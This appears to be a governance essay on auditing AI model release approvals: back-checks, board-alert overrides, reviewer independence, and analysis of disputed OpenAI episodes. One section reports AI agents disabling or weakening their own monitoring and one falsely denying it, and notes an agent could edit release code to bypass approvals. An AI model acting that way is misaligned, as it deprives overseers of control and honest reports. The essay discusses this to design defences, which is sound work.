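Gomez and colleagues propose that auditors read the minutes of the board and its risk committee and look for any release that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns. This test is useful, but it can find only the concerns that were recorded in the minutes. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees who know others will read what they write might censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no trace. A company should therefore let nervous reviewers give their objections to the auditor, who can record them anonymously.

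### Back-checks by someone who reports to the board

A valid signature shows only that a reviewer's key signed an approval. Someone still has to ask the reviewer whether they read the test results, understood which users the approval covered, and felt free to refuse.

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that AI companies should give this kind of work to internal auditors, employees who assess how well a company manages its risks and who report to the board of directors instead of to senior management. Banks and most listed companies have them. Schuett expects the people who carry out a safety framework to have strong incentives to find the safeguards good enough, since a pause would be very expensive, and he worries that they may comply only superficially. Auditors could detect superficial compliance by attending meetings, interviewing staff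 and reading documents.

Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of models, technical systems and governance, and place release gates and override controls under governance. Governance audits are the cheapest and disrupt launches least, because they consist mostly of interviews and reading. But they can miss technical failures. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit bureau Equifax had written policies for handling risks and incidents, yet it left known security holes open. An auditor of sign-offs therefore also needs some technical evidence, at least a list of the models actually running.

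A back-check should start from that list, because an auditor who samples from the list of approvals will miss any model that nobody submitted for review. For each release in the sample, the auditor finds the approval and asks the people who signed it which version they reviewed, for which users, what they read themselves, and whether anyone disagreed. The signers should answer before seeing the record again. When nurses double-checked medicines, the second nurse had usually already heard the first nurse's answer, which made the second check much less useful. The auditor should also repeat a small part of the testers' work.

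Suppose a company makes 40 releases a year and back-checks 10 of them at random. If one approval is false, it has a 10 in 40 chance of being in the sample, or 25%. If four are false, the chance that the sample misses all of them is

(30/40) × (29/39) × (28/38) × (27/37) ≈ 0.30,

so the auditor catches at least one 70% of the time.

| Releases back-checked, out of 40 | Chance of catching a single false approval | Chance of catching at least one of four |
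|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 43% |
| 10 | 25% | 70% |
| 17 | 43% | 90% |
| 20 | 50% | 95% |

These figures assume the auditor always recognizes a false approval. If the auditor recognizes only half of those in the sample, ten back-checks catch a single false approval 12.5% of the time and at least one of four 42% of the time. Ten back-checks a year are therefore a reasonable way to discover habitual false approvals, but they will probably miss an isolated one.

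Back-checks also deter people, but less than checks before a launch do. In the inspection game, a leader who stood to gain 10 from a false claim and lose 40 if caught would stop lying once colleagues checked more than 20% of claims, because a check also prevented the launch. An auditor who arrives a month later can't undo the launch, so the leader keeps the 10 even if caught. The rate then has to exceed 10/40, or 25%, and ten back-checks in forty only matches that threshold. With a flagship launch worth 200, a penalty of 40 wouldn't deter the leader even if the auditor checked every release afterward. The auditor should therefore back-check all flagship releases before launch and use the random sample for the rest.

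The back-check has better evidence than any of the other rules because a randomized trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat included one, though only in combination with other changes.

Outside reviewers could do some of this work. Homewood and colleagues describe yearly reviews in which an outside firm would check whether a company follows its own framework by turning the framework's promises into specific controls and testing a random set of them. The evidence they list includes approval emails and interviews with staff. They note that employees sometimes tell such reviewers about problems they haven't mentioned to senior management. But outside reviewers also bring security risks. An insider at Amazon Web Services learned of a weakness during a security review and later used it to access data belonging to the bank Capital One.

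### Overrides that tell the board

Sometimes a company can't wait for its reviewers. If attackers are exploiting a flaw in a released model at three in the morning, the engineers may need to replace the model within the hour. A release procedure with no emergency option would tempt them to build a secret way around it.

Two named people, such as the chief executive and the head of security, could therefore start a model without the panel's approval. The release system would record their reasons, limit the override to a few days, and immediately message every director, so nobody would have to decide whether the board needed to know. At NASA, by contrast, the shuttle program's manager depended on Lawrence Mulloy's office to report the O-ring waivers.

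This rule can accommodate a policy like OpenAI's, which lets the chief executive decide without the advisory group. When that happens, the record shows that the release lacked the group's recommendation, so nobody can later claim the group approved it.

No study seems to have measured how well automatic alerts work in this setting, so the argument for them rests on cases like NASA's. Directors may also stop reading the alerts if they arrive every week. An auditor should check every override afterward and tell the board how many there were. A company that uses twenty overrides in a year probably has too few reviewers or too many launches. When a model goes out without the required sign-off, Gomez and colleagues suggest an unscheduled audit, which takes six to eight weeks. Although that is fast for an audit, it is far too slow to protect the model's first users, so the directors need the alert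 as well.

### The DSB episodes under this procedure

Each of the three disputed episodes from the GPT-4 period would have run into a different rule.

With a record that reviewers filled in themselves, Helen Toner could have checked during the board meeting whether three GPT-4 enhancements had been approved, as Altman reportedly claimed. The lock on the release system would not have helped her, because nobody was trying to launch anything at the meeting.

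The lock would have stopped Microsoft's test in India only if Microsoft's servers had it too. OpenAI could have made that a condition of sharing the model. Without the lock, an auditor with access to Microsoft's list of running models might have found the test later. If Microsoft had used an emergency override, Tasha McCauley and the other directors would have received a message.

If only the review body could grant exemptions, the legal department's opinion would not have affected whether GPT-4 Turbo could launch, whatever Altman had heard from the lawyers. Even if Murati had believed in the exemption she says he described and had checked with nobody, the release system would not have run the model.

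This is a weak test of the procedure, because these episodes helped suggest its rules. None of the three involved a sign-off on a check that was never done, which is the hardest kind for software to catch.

### Approvals claimed by AI agents

AI agents, as well as people, now report that checks are complete. An agent preparing a release may misread a friendly message from a reviewer and tell the engineers that the panel approved the release. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the software that monitors them, and that one then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched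 off.

The procedure needs few changes to deal with this, since the release system already ignores claims about approval. Reviewers should keep their private keys on devices that a person has to touch to sign, so that an agent working on a reviewer's computer can't sign for them. SLSA defines the trusted people who approve code as humans, but it lets an organization permanently exempt a trusted robot from human review, for example to copy code from one place to another. An AI company should not extend that exception to safety sign-offs or to changes in the release system's code, which an agent could otherwise edit to bypass the approval check.

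### Ways around the procedure

Leaders often choose the reviewers, as the chief executive does at OpenAI. A signature proves that a reviewer approved a model, but not that she could have refused and kept her seat. The board could require its own consent to appoint or remove a reviewer, and it should hire the auditor itself. Even that may not be enough, because senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors who are independent on paper, as Schuett warns. Gomez and colleagues think the best balance is an in-house audit chief who brings in outside specialists for the most important work. But if the company's managers choose and pay those specialists, they repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

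The engineers who administer the release system could also change its rules. Torres-Arias and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who obtains the project owner's key can write a new layout and bypass everything else. They recommend requiring several keys and keeping them offline. An AI company could give one of those keys to the board's auditor, so that managers and administrators could not change the list of reviewers by themselves. Administrators might instead copy the weights to a server without the lock. Keeping the weights encrypted, and releasing the decryption key only to servers that have the lock, would make this harder. A determined group of insiders could still do it, but a leader who could previously bypass review with one false sentence would need several accomplices with technical skills.

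Relabelling a model as a minor update achieves less than it would under most current policies, because the release system identifies models by the hash of their weights, and new weights need a new decision whatever the update is called. Exemptions for whole classes of change are the weak spot. Reviewers should define them by properties that software can measure, such as whether the weights file is identical, and avoid words like "minor". They should also compare each update with the last version that had a full review. If they compare it only with the previous update, twenty small changes can add up to a very different model that nobody has examined, much as NASA gradually came to accept O-ring damage.

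The procedure is probably most likely to fail because signing becomes routine, as ticking boxes on a surgical checklist can. Forty releases a year with five reviewers each require two hundred signatures, few enough for people to give each one some thought. If there were two thousand, people would be tempted to sign without reading. The company can keep the number down by openly exempting harmless changes, and can ask each signatory to write a sentence about what they examined. Some will soon paste in the same sentence every time, but an auditor can easily spot that.

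The technical steps are quick, which matters to a company that may fear falling behind its rivals. Torres-Arias and colleagues found that checking the signatures added less than 0.6 seconds to an installation. Computing the hash of a very large model takes longer, probably some minutes, but the company can do that while it copies the files. Most back-checks happen after the launch, so they don't delay it. The review itself takes far more time, but companies with a safety framework have already promised to do one.

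Auditors can cause longer delays when they find something wrong. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks an internal audit would probably have found flaws in its methods, which might have added weeks or months. He argues that rushed releases are expensive too. Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. That one case doesn't show that delays save companies money on average, and Homewood and colleagues concede that outside reviews may cost too much for smaller companies. Gomez and colleagues estimate that major model releases are about 110 days apart, so an audit that delays a release by six to eight weeks could take up to half of that time. A company that can't take on the expense or the delay could still start with the reviewers' own record, which needs little more than a shared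 page and a rule that only reviewers may write on it.
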